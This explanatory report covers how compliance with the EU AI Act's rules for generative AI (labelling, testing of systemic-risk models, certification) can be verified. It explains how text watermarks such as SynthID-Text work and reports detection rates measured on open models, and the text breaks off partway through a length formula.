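# Verifying testing, labelling and certification rules for generative AI, and what fairness audits would require

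## What the European rules require and what it means to verify them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages up to 2028, or up to 2030 for some public-sector systems. Most of the Act covers AI used where mistakes can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as in hiring or medical devices. Other parts cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) and the large general-purpose models on which many of those systems run.

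The three duties that bear most directly on generative AI require companies to mark and label what their systems produce, test the most capable models for dangerous behaviour, and certify systems meant for certain sensitive uses. Any company can say it has done these things, but an outsider can often check only one half of a given duty.

### Providers and deployers

The Act places its obligations mainly on two kinds of actor. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of official answers to common questions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A provider in Seoul has the same obligations as one in Paris if people in the EU use its system's output.

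A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in the course of its work. If an advertising agency generates a video, the deployer is the agency, not the animator on its staff who types the prompts. The Act does not cover someone who makes fake videos at home for fun, unless the hobby becomes a regular source of income.

A firm that takes a general chatbot and sells it as a tool for screening job applicants becomes the provider of a new, high-risk system. It then needs information about the chatbot that only the original maker has. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and is also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original maker to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the maker has clearly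 specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use may determine whether the new provider can get the evidence it needs.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the Commission's help desk for the Act considers the existing definitions of systems and models broad enough to cover agents.

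### Marking and labelling: Article 50

Article 50 sets different duties for the two roles. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also include a machine-readable marking in their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The marking can be, for example, a watermark embedded in the content itself or signed metadata attached to a file.

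Deployers must label deepfakes with a notice that people can see or hear. Deepfakes are AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Anyone checking compliance has to account for the exceptions. The marking duty does not extend to source code, very short strings of characters, output that only other machines read, or standard editing such as spelling correction. Published text needs no label if a person holds legal responsibility for publishing it and either someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. Running a spell-checker does not count as review. Whether an unlabelled article about a disease outbreak is lawful may therefore depend on the review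 or editorial control it received before publication, which readers cannot determine from the text.

A voluntary code of practice sets out in more detail how companies can comply. It had more than 180 signatories when the rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

China and California impose comparable duties. China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, and requires large providers to offer the public a free detection tool. The state legislature moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

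### Testing the most capable models: Article 55

The testing duty applies to models, which chatbots and other products are built on. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some paperwork to complete. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have to do more. *Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the provision, defines systemic risks as those that come from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the model. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful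 manipulation and loss of human control over the system.

Providers of these models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 names no protocol and sets no pass mark. It also leaves the testing to the provider, so a regulator ordinarily receives only the provider's account of its own tests.

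### Certifying high-risk uses: Article 43

A generative AI system needs a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale, only if it counts as high-risk. A system is high-risk if its intended use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, or if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under existing product law. For example, a model needs a conformity assessment if it is sold to employers for ranking applicants, but not if it is sold for drafting marketing copy.

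According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most systems on the list of sensitive uses carry out the assessment themselves, with no outside body involved, so what a buyer receives as a "certificate" is often only the provider's own assessment.

### The timetable

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council changed several of the Act's dates, three weeks before most of it was due to apply. The dates are now as follows.

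| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Provider | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Labelling deepfakes and public-interest text (Article 50) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking output, systems new to the market since 2 August 2026 (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
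| Marking output, older systems (Article 50) | Provider | 2 December 2026 |
| Conformity assessment for listed sensitive uses (Article 43) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Conformity assessment for AI in regulated products (Article 43) | Provider | 2 August 2028 |

The testing duty and the other obligations on providers of general-purpose models began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In practice, these powers belong to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and says the office can demand access to the models.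 The office can also commission independent evaluations that extend to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a provider could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged design without a certificate. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but other systems have no final deadline. To establish that an uncertified hiring tool found in 2029 breaks the rules, a researcher will have to find out when it first went on sale and what the provider has changed since then.

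### Claim, evidence, checker, error rate

Verifying compliance requires a claim specific enough to be false, evidence that would show whether it is true, someone able to examine that evidence, and some idea of how often the result of the examination is wrong.

The claim that a company complies with Article 50 is too vague to test. The article requires markings to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art, but it sets no numerical threshold. A checker needs a more specific claim, such as "the provider's detector finds the marking in nine out of ten 500-word texts from this model, after a user has replaced one word in twenty". If the provider has published such a figure, the checker can try to refute it. Otherwise, the checker and provider will first have to agree on one.

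Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, show how narrow a testable claim can be. Their claim is that a text carries the watermark of one named provider, from a stated version of the model, as read by a stated version of the detector, during the period when a particular secret key was in use. That claim is false for human writing, text from other companies' models, output that the provider lawfully left unmarked, and marked text edited until the signal disappeared. A negative result therefore does not prove that a human wrote the text, and a positive result does not establish who submitted it or takes responsibility for it.

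With Article 55, it is easy to mistake evidence that a model was tested for evidence that it resists attack. A provider's records can show whether adversarial testing took place, but the testers may have been unskilled or the attacks easy, so verifying that the model resists attack requires someone to attack it again.

Providers know their own systems best, but they also have the most to gain from passing a check. Journalists and academics have less reason to be lenient, though they usually have much less access. A regulator can compel access but may lack the staff to use it. The European Parliament and Council apparently shared this concern, since their amendment requires the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

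Compliance statements most often leave out error rates. Suppose a tester opens 300 separate conversations with a chatbot, and the notice that it is an AI appears every time. A chatbot that omits the notice in one conversation out of 100 would still pass this test about one time in twenty, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05. Passing the test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Even at that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would leave 100 people a day uninformed. These figures also depend on the test conversations resembling those of ordinary users, an assumption that is often weaker than the calculation itself.

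Checks can also find a fault, or a marking, where there is none. Delbianco and colleagues set separate limits on how often their watermark test attributes a text to a provider whose marking it does not carry and how often it clears a text that does carry the marking. When the evidence is too weak to respect both limits, the test returns "inconclusive". Forcing a yes or no from weak evidence would only shift the errors onto whoever falls on the wrong side of the threshold, though regulators may find an inconclusive result unsatisfying. A conformity assessment, by contrast, ends in a pass with no stated error rate. Estimating that rate would require re-examining a sample of certified systems, and the duty to certify them does not apply for another year.

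### Who can get hold of the evidence

Claims about compliance differ most in how hard the evidence is to reach, and they sort into three groups on that basis.

When a deployer publishes a deepfake, the disclosure must be perceptible to ordinary people at first exposure, without special tools. The European Commission says explicitly that a hidden marking is not enough. Anyone can therefore check whether a known deepfake is labelled by playing the video. It is harder to establish that an unlabelled video breaks the rule, because it does so only if AI made or altered it, and a viewer who suspects this may have no way to find out.

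Checking other claims requires the provider's cooperation. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text. Uuk reports that, according to Anthropic, readers will not be able to tell watermarked text from any other, so they cannot check the claim by reading. Detecting a text watermark generally requires a key that the provider controls, and the code of practice lets providers restrict access to text detectors for as long as the results are liable to mislead. If a provider opens its detector to everyone, anyone can test the claim. Until then, academics have to ask the provider for access, while the AI Office can insist on access to the systems it supervises. Checking most claims about model testing also requires the provider's cooperation.

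Verifying the remaining claims requires institutions that are not yet in place, and a provider could not make up for their absence by opening all its files. One such claim is that a hiring tool meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council postponed those requirements because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were both late. Until there is a standard, a provider and its critics can each choose their own measure of adequate accuracy or acceptable bias, and each can be right by the measure they chose. In August 2026 the European Commission was still reminding member states that enforcement would depend on their designating the authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

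## How compliance is shown: self-assessment, standards, notified bodies and regulators

A provider holds most of the evidence about its own system, so the rules must specify who else examines that evidence and when. The provider of a hiring tool examines it alone before the sale, and an authority may examine it afterwards. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models send the AI Office a report. For the marking of AI output, no outsider has to examine anything until an authority asks.

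### Who assesses a high-risk system

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to follow a procedure called internal control. The steps are set out in *Annex VI* of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. The company first checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, training data, accuracy and human oversight. It also checks that the development process and the plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

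If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark (the letters on toys and kettles sold in Europe) and registers the software in an EU database. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists all three as conditions for selling a high-risk system. Nobody outside the company has to have read the technical documentation by then, but the company keeps it for ten years in case an authority asks to see it.

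Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only uses on the Act's list that can need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating systems for hiring, education and government services, but Article 43, as reproduced on the EU legislation website SpringLex (2024), leaves all of those to internal control.

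| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and the other listed uses apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Biometrics on the notified-body route, for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | The market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
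| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A provider that needs a notified body can choose any notified body. It submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system for the body to examine. Annex VII of the Act gives the body access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the provider's own tests do not convince the body, the body must run adequate tests itself. The body can ask for the trained model, including its parameters, only with a reasoned request and after every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products.

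For AI in regulated products, the July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that the product already undergoes. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can skip it only if it has also applied standards or official specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

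### What a harmonised standard changes

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission has asked the European standards organisations to write in support of a law. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, write the standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee drafts each standard, the members comment on it in a stage called the enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the published standard against the Act and, if it finds the standard accurate, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

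That citation gives the standard its legal force. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the relevant requirements unless they have evidence that it does not. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits this presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof".

The first standard to complete these steps was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, described the draft as translating Article 17, the Act's article on quality management, into controls on governance, documentation and evidence.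 These controls govern how a company works, and the presumption of conformity would cover only those procedures. A provider could have excellent procedures for testing its hiring tool and still sell one that ranks applicants badly.

Standards for the system itself are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft when it went to members for enquiry in May. A provider of face-recognition software cannot assess its own product until there are standards or official specifications to apply, but a provider of hiring software can do so without them.

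CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well at the enquiry, leaving the committee to deal with the comments in the next version. A standard may therefore gain legal force before the committee fixes a serious gap that a critic spotted at the enquiry. The European Commission said in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that providers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant", so it matters who writes the standards and who can observe the process. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked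 the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed.

### Whether there will be enough notified bodies

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own country, which checks its independence and competence and then notifies the Commission and the other member states.

Because these national arrangements are running late, the European Parliament and Council tried to reduce the backlog. Bodies that already certify medical devices and other regulated products can now, where the product law allows it, have AI added to their remit through a single application and assessment. Until that happens, they can assess AI in the products they already cover, provided that an authority has checked their independence and competence against the AI Act's criteria. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under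 the Act. A new list of codes sets out which types of AI system each body may assess, so a body experienced in certifying pacemakers cannot automatically certify face recognition.

This stopgap covers only AI in regulated products. Biometric systems need bodies designated under the AI Act from 2 December 2027, eight months before the rules for products begin. If too few bodies are designated by then, providers without standards to follow will have no lawful way to put new systems on the market.

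### When the model underneath changes

A hiring tool may run on another company's language model, and model makers replace their models often. If the model changes every three months, a four-year certificate would span sixteen versions. The original assessment still counts unless a change is a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as one that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

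A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering and information technology, notes an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. This exception suits a system that keeps learning from new data within stated limits, but it is less clear that it suits replacing one model with another. The hiring company could document that it will accept any new version that makes no more ranking errors than the old one on a fixed set of applications, but another company would not yet have built that version. The Act does not specify whether documenting such a test in advance is enough to qualify for the exception.

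If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider makes that decision alone, and it bears the cost of a new assessment if it decides the change is substantial. An outsider who wants to dispute the decision needs to know which model version the provider assessed, which version is running now, and how the two differ on the tests in the file, but the CE mark includes none of this information.

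The hiring company may not know either, if its supplier updates the model without notice. The Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but under the July 2026 amendment the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A sensible agreement would include advance notice of updates and continued access to the old version for a period, so that the two can be compared.

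### General-purpose models: a report to the AI Office

Nobody certifies a general-purpose model. Until a harmonised standard exists, Article 55 lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their testing duties. The Commission published that code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

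Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, the provider writes a framework describing how it will assess and limit systemic risks. It then tests each model, decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The tests must be rigorous enough that their results hold outside the test setting and others can reproduce them. Testers must also make a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do. Otherwise a model might fail a test on, say, planning a cyberattack only because it lacked the right tools or instructions.

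Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires a signatory to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. The first applies if the signatory can show that, for that risk, the model is at least about as safe as a reference model whose risks are already well understood. The second applies if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security.

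External testing is therefore the default for a new frontier model, but the provider is the first to judge whether an exception applies. A provider that used no external evaluators must justify this in its report to the AI Office. The public does not automatically see that justification, though it may know that no independent evaluator tested the model.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 of the same code requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. The provider must describe this allocation in its framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a planned test did not take place, the AI Office can use the framework to work out whom to question and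 whether they had the means to run it.

### Marking: the provider's own tests

The main way to show compliance with the marking rules is to follow the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drafted as independent experts and the Commission published in June 2026. Commitment 4 in its section for providers requires signatories to document, at a high level, how they have carried out the code's measures. They must also test their markings and detectors under conditions that represent real-world use, both before their systems go on the market and regularly afterwards. A company that builds on someone else's model can rely on the model provider's tests but remains responsible for the result.

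The code requires signatories to measure error rates but sets no maximum, and there are no recognised benchmarks to test against yet. Until such benchmarks emerge, in particular ones that the AI Office endorses, signatories test "according to internal benchmarks and industry best practices". They can bring in independent experts, especially to attack the markings, but this is optional. The code uses "will" for mandatory measures and "may" for optional ones, and it uses "may" for independent experts.

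A provider can thus choose the texts, the edits and the detection threshold, run the test and report that its watermark did well. Even if the figures are honest, a reader cannot tell whether they reflect a strong watermark or an easy test, or compare them with another provider's figures, which will come from different texts and edits.

If an authority makes a reasoned request and needs the material for its work, the signatory has to hand over the compliance documentation and give access to its markings and detectors. Access is more useful than the documentation because the authority can run its own texts through the detector. The measure on requests mentions only the high-level account of how the provider complies, not the test results, although another part of the code makes internal testing subject to the authorities' review. An authority would do well to ask for the test results specifically.

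### What the Commission's approval of the marking code means

Delbianco and colleagues report that the Commission found on 8 July 2026 that the code adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and that the AI Board, which brings together the member states, did the same a day later. The Commission assessed the code and not any signatory's product, so its finding is not official approval of a company's watermarks, though companies may be tempted to present it that way. The finding means roughly that a provider who does everything in the code will meet the legal duty. Nobody has to check whether a given provider does so before its product goes on sale.

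The finding does not create a presumption of conformity either. Article 40 gives that effect to harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, and the code is not one. The code's opening pages state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". When a provider relies on a cited standard, an authority that disputes its compliance has to produce evidence against it, whereas a signatory of the code has to show that its watermark is good enough if the authority doubts it.

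Signing still has advantages. In its guidelines on Article 50, the Commission calls the code the only practical framework with EU-wide recognition for showing compliance. According to Delbianco and colleagues, providers that don't sign have to explain and document their own methods, may have to compare them with the code point by point, and may face more requests for information. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, also expects authorities to use the code as their main reference point, but stresses that signing guarantees nothing.

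The European Commission has told prospective signatories that future enforcement "will focus on monitoring adherence to the code". If authorities mostly check whether a signatory has followed the listed steps, a provider with good paperwork but a weak watermark could go unnoticed for a long time. The July 2026 amendment does provide a fallback for the code as a whole, allowing the Commission to set binding common rules if it finds a marking code inadequate.

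### What an authority can demand afterwards

Because checks before a sale depend so much on what the provider reports, the authorities' powers after the sale matter a great deal. A national market surveillance authority can demand a high-risk system's technical documentation and the data the provider used to train and test it. The authority can get the source code only with a reasoned request, and only if the code is necessary to assess conformity and checks based on the data and documents were insufficient.

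The AI Office replaces the national authorities for systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, and for those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. A chatbot from a company that also built the model therefore comes under the AI Office, while an image app from a start-up that pays to use the same model comes under a national authority, even if both use identical marking technology. National authorities remain responsible for some systems that would otherwise come under the AI Office, including those in regulated products and those that police forces and banks provide.

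The July 2026 amendment gives the AI Office strong powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it or preserve data, and can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. A company that refuses to cooperate risks periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can ask the AI Office to step in, and the office has four months to agree or explain its refusal.

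Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can also obtain documentation where they need it for their work. They go through the market surveillance authority, which must request from the provider any material it does not already have. An equality body looking into a hiring tool could get the provider's bias tests this way, but the Act does not require the provider to have run the tests the body would have chosen.

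Journalists and researchers have none of these powers. They can lodge a complaint, which the AI Office may act on before it opens a formal investigation. The Office must also publish its decisions on breaches, including the company's name and the main findings. Outsiders can often do no more in practice than collect evidence through ordinary use of a system and give it to an authority that can demand the remaining evidence.

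### Should providers assess themselves?

One argument for self-assessment is that it costs providers less. A notified body charges fees, and a small company also loses staff time answering its questions. The European Parliament and Council already consider the Act's burden on companies heavier than expected and have created a simplified documentation form for smaller firms. If every hiring tool needed an outside assessment, large vendors would absorb the expense more easily than start-ups.

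Speed is a stronger argument against outside assessment. Models change every few months, and there may not be enough notified bodies even for the few uses that now need them. An assessor with a six-month queue would often certify versions that had already been replaced. Providers might also delay safety updates to avoid rejoining the queue.

A provider's engineers know where the data were sparse and which cases failed in development, and they can fix a fault on the day they find it. A visiting assessor sees a file and some test results, and may not know what to ask.

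The usual objection to self-assessment is that outsiders have little reason to believe the result. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and seldom share the results. Under internal control, the public sees the same CE mark and database entry whether the provider did the work carefully or carelessly.

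A provider that assesses its own system carelessly risks a fine and an order to take it off the market. How much that deters providers depends on the odds of getting caught. If authorities examined one hiring tool in a hundred, a €15 million fine would have an expected cost of €150,000 for a provider whose tool would fail, which may well be less than the cost of a delayed launch. Notified bodies also have conflicts of interest, since the provider chooses and pays them. But a notified body can lose its designation, and with it the right to certify anyone's AI systems, while a provider can keep assessing its own hiring tools no matter how badly it did so last time.

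The argument from knowledge is the best of the three, but it supports less than its defenders want. It is a good reason to have the provider run the tests, but not to let the provider also choose the measure, set the pass mark and decide whether it has passed. Standards with thresholds would settle the measure and the pass mark without adding outside assessors. Providers of hiring tools would still decide whether they had passed, but an authority or equality body that obtained the file could at least check that decision against a fixed pass mark.

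## Marking text: what a watermark detector can and cannot show

A provider that follows the marking code tests its watermark on texts and edits it has picked itself. To judge such a test, an outsider has to know what a detector measures and how much text it needs.

Text is also hard to mark. An image file can carry a signed record of its origin, but a paragraph loses any such record when someone pastes it into an email. The mark therefore has to be in the choice of words.

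### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model gives every option in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the words "The weather today was cold and" might continue with "grey" or "overcast". Readers seldom care which word follows, so the software uses a random number to pick one.

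A sampling-based watermark uses a secret key to produce that random number. The best-documented method is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe. It picks each token in four steps:

1. The software combines the secret key with the previous four tokens to compute a number called the seed. Anyone who has the key and the text can compute the same seed again later.
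2. The seed gives every candidate token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. Without the key, these scores look like coin tosses.
3. The software draws a set of candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance settles ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

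To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores of all its tokens and averages them. A person who writes without the key picks high-scoring and low-scoring words equally often, so unmarked text averages about 0.5. Watermarked text averages higher because the generator tended to pick high-scoring candidates. The detector needs the key but not the model, so it takes little compute to run.

Favouring some words doesn't have to make the writing worse. If only two candidates compete in each match, the probability of each word stays the same when averaged over all possible seeds. For example, "grey" has the advantage after some sequences of four tokens and "overcast" after others. However, different answers to the same prompt become somewhat more alike. Providers can let more than two candidates compete, which makes the watermark easier to detect but shifts the model's word choices and lowers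 quality.

Google uses the gentler setting in its Gemini chatbot. Before adopting it, the company compared real users' ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates each differed by at most 0.02 percent between the marked and unmarked text. Google ran this test itself and published only the totals.

### Length and freedom of choice

The watermark is weaker when the model has less freedom to choose between tokens. Delbianco and colleagues calculate the effect for a single-round tournament between two candidates, where C is the probability that both are the same token. If they are the same, the winner scores 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates have a 0, so it scores 1 three times in four. The expected score is therefore 1/2 + (1 − C)/4.

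When the model has two equally likely choices for the next word, C is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625. When one word has a probability of 90 percent and another has the remaining 10, C is 0.82 and the expected score falls to about 0.545. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica", so C is close to 1 and the expected score is about 0.5, the same as for unmarked text.

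These excesses over 0.5 are small, so the detector needs many tokens to distinguish them from chance. Ten coin tosses give six or more heads over a third of the time, but a thousand tosses practically never give 600 or more. A long essay can therefore give a clear result when a short product review by the same model does not.

Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to assign a higher probability to a single next token, which leaves less randomness for embedding the watermark. A provider that replaces its model should therefore measure detection again, even if the watermarking software has not changed.

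### The 200-token rule and the Claude watermark

Signatories of the marking code must watermark free-form text (text outside a file format) longer than 200 tokens. Unlike images, this text does not need a second kind of marking. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge in the code that the watermark may be less reliable at this length than in very long texts.

The drafters discussed the length at which text needs a watermark with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. This threshold has more to do with writing quality than with detection. Uuk reports that Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, responded to complaints about bad writing by saying that the watermark harms quality only in very short texts. A text can therefore be long enough to need a watermark but too short for a detector to find the watermark.

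Providers that restrict access to their text detectors while the results are unreliable must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need. These include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. Delbianco and colleagues point out that this creates an awkward incentive, since a provider with a poor detector has a better excuse to withhold it from the public.

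The code also entitles anyone who uses a detector to a signed copy of the result, with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the text. In a dispute, both sides can then confirm which version of the text the detector scored.

No current method clearly satisfies the law in full. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) compared the main approaches against the Act's four criteria for markings and found that none met them all. The Act requires only what is technically feasible, so a provider can comply without fully meeting the criteria.

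Anthropic described its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, on 14 August 2026. It applies to users worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to Europe. Users objected within days, mainly because they expected it to degrade code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now also covers many models released before August, although six of these may not carry it reliably under some developer settings.

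The detector is in private preview. The kinds of organisation listed in the code can apply for access, as can some companies that must check their own Claude output. A reader who wonders whether AI wrote an article, or a student whose teacher suspects that AI wrote their essay, has no right to use it.

### Tests on two open models

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models whose weights anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They had no access to a detector for Claude, and nobody outside Anthropic can turn off Claude's watermark to see what difference it makes.

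For each of 500 open-ended questions, the researchers generated one response with the watermark and one without it, using the same random seed. They also generated a second unwatermarked response from a different seed to measure how much ordinary responses differ by chance. They repeated the procedure on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

Before running the tests, the researchers decided what would count as no meaningful difference. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, could change by up to 5 percent. An AI judge that wasn't told which response was watermarked could choose the watermarked one 45 to 55 percent of the time. The share of programs that passed their tests could change by up to five percentage points.

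The prose results stayed well within these limits, and the watermark changed the prose no more than a new random seed did. Perplexity fell by 0.3 percent on both models, and the judge preferred the watermarked text 50.1 percent of the time on Gemma and 51.5 percent on Llama.

Of Gemma's watermarked programs, 61.8 percent passed, compared with 61.4 percent of its unmarked ones. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent with the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues describe the loss as three points at most, which slightly understates Llama's 3.1-point drop. The margin of error on that drop extends just past their five-point limit, so they did not show that the watermark is harmless to Llama's code.

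Detection was much weaker than the public argument about an inescapable watermark suggests. The detection rates below are for a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts. The last two rows give the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measurement | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
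| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Prose at full length, marked scores higher | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Code at full length, marked scores higher | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detector missed about three in five watermarked texts at the shortest length for which the code of practice requires a watermark. At twice that length, it still missed more than two in five.

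The detector had very little to score in programs. Between 25 and 31 percent of them were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, and fewer than 1 percent of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens. Source code is exempt from the marking duty, but Nemecek and colleagues assume that it must be detectable like everything else, so they consider this a compliance problem. The weakness matters more for other text in which the model has little choice of words, such as short factual answers.

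These detection rates come from two small models, English-only prompts and a detector that used a plain average of the scores, so they are not estimates for Claude or Gemini. Google has also released a trained detector, and Dathathri and colleagues found that some other ways of scoring improve detection. A provider with a better detector could publish the equivalent rates at 200 and 400 tokens.

### How much text a detector needs

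Delbianco and colleagues offer a formula for the length at which a watermark becomes reliably detectable:

n ≈ (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (4ε²(1−δ)^(2(h+1)))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of tokens that the detector can score.
- α is the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly reports as marked.
- β is the share of marked texts that it misses.
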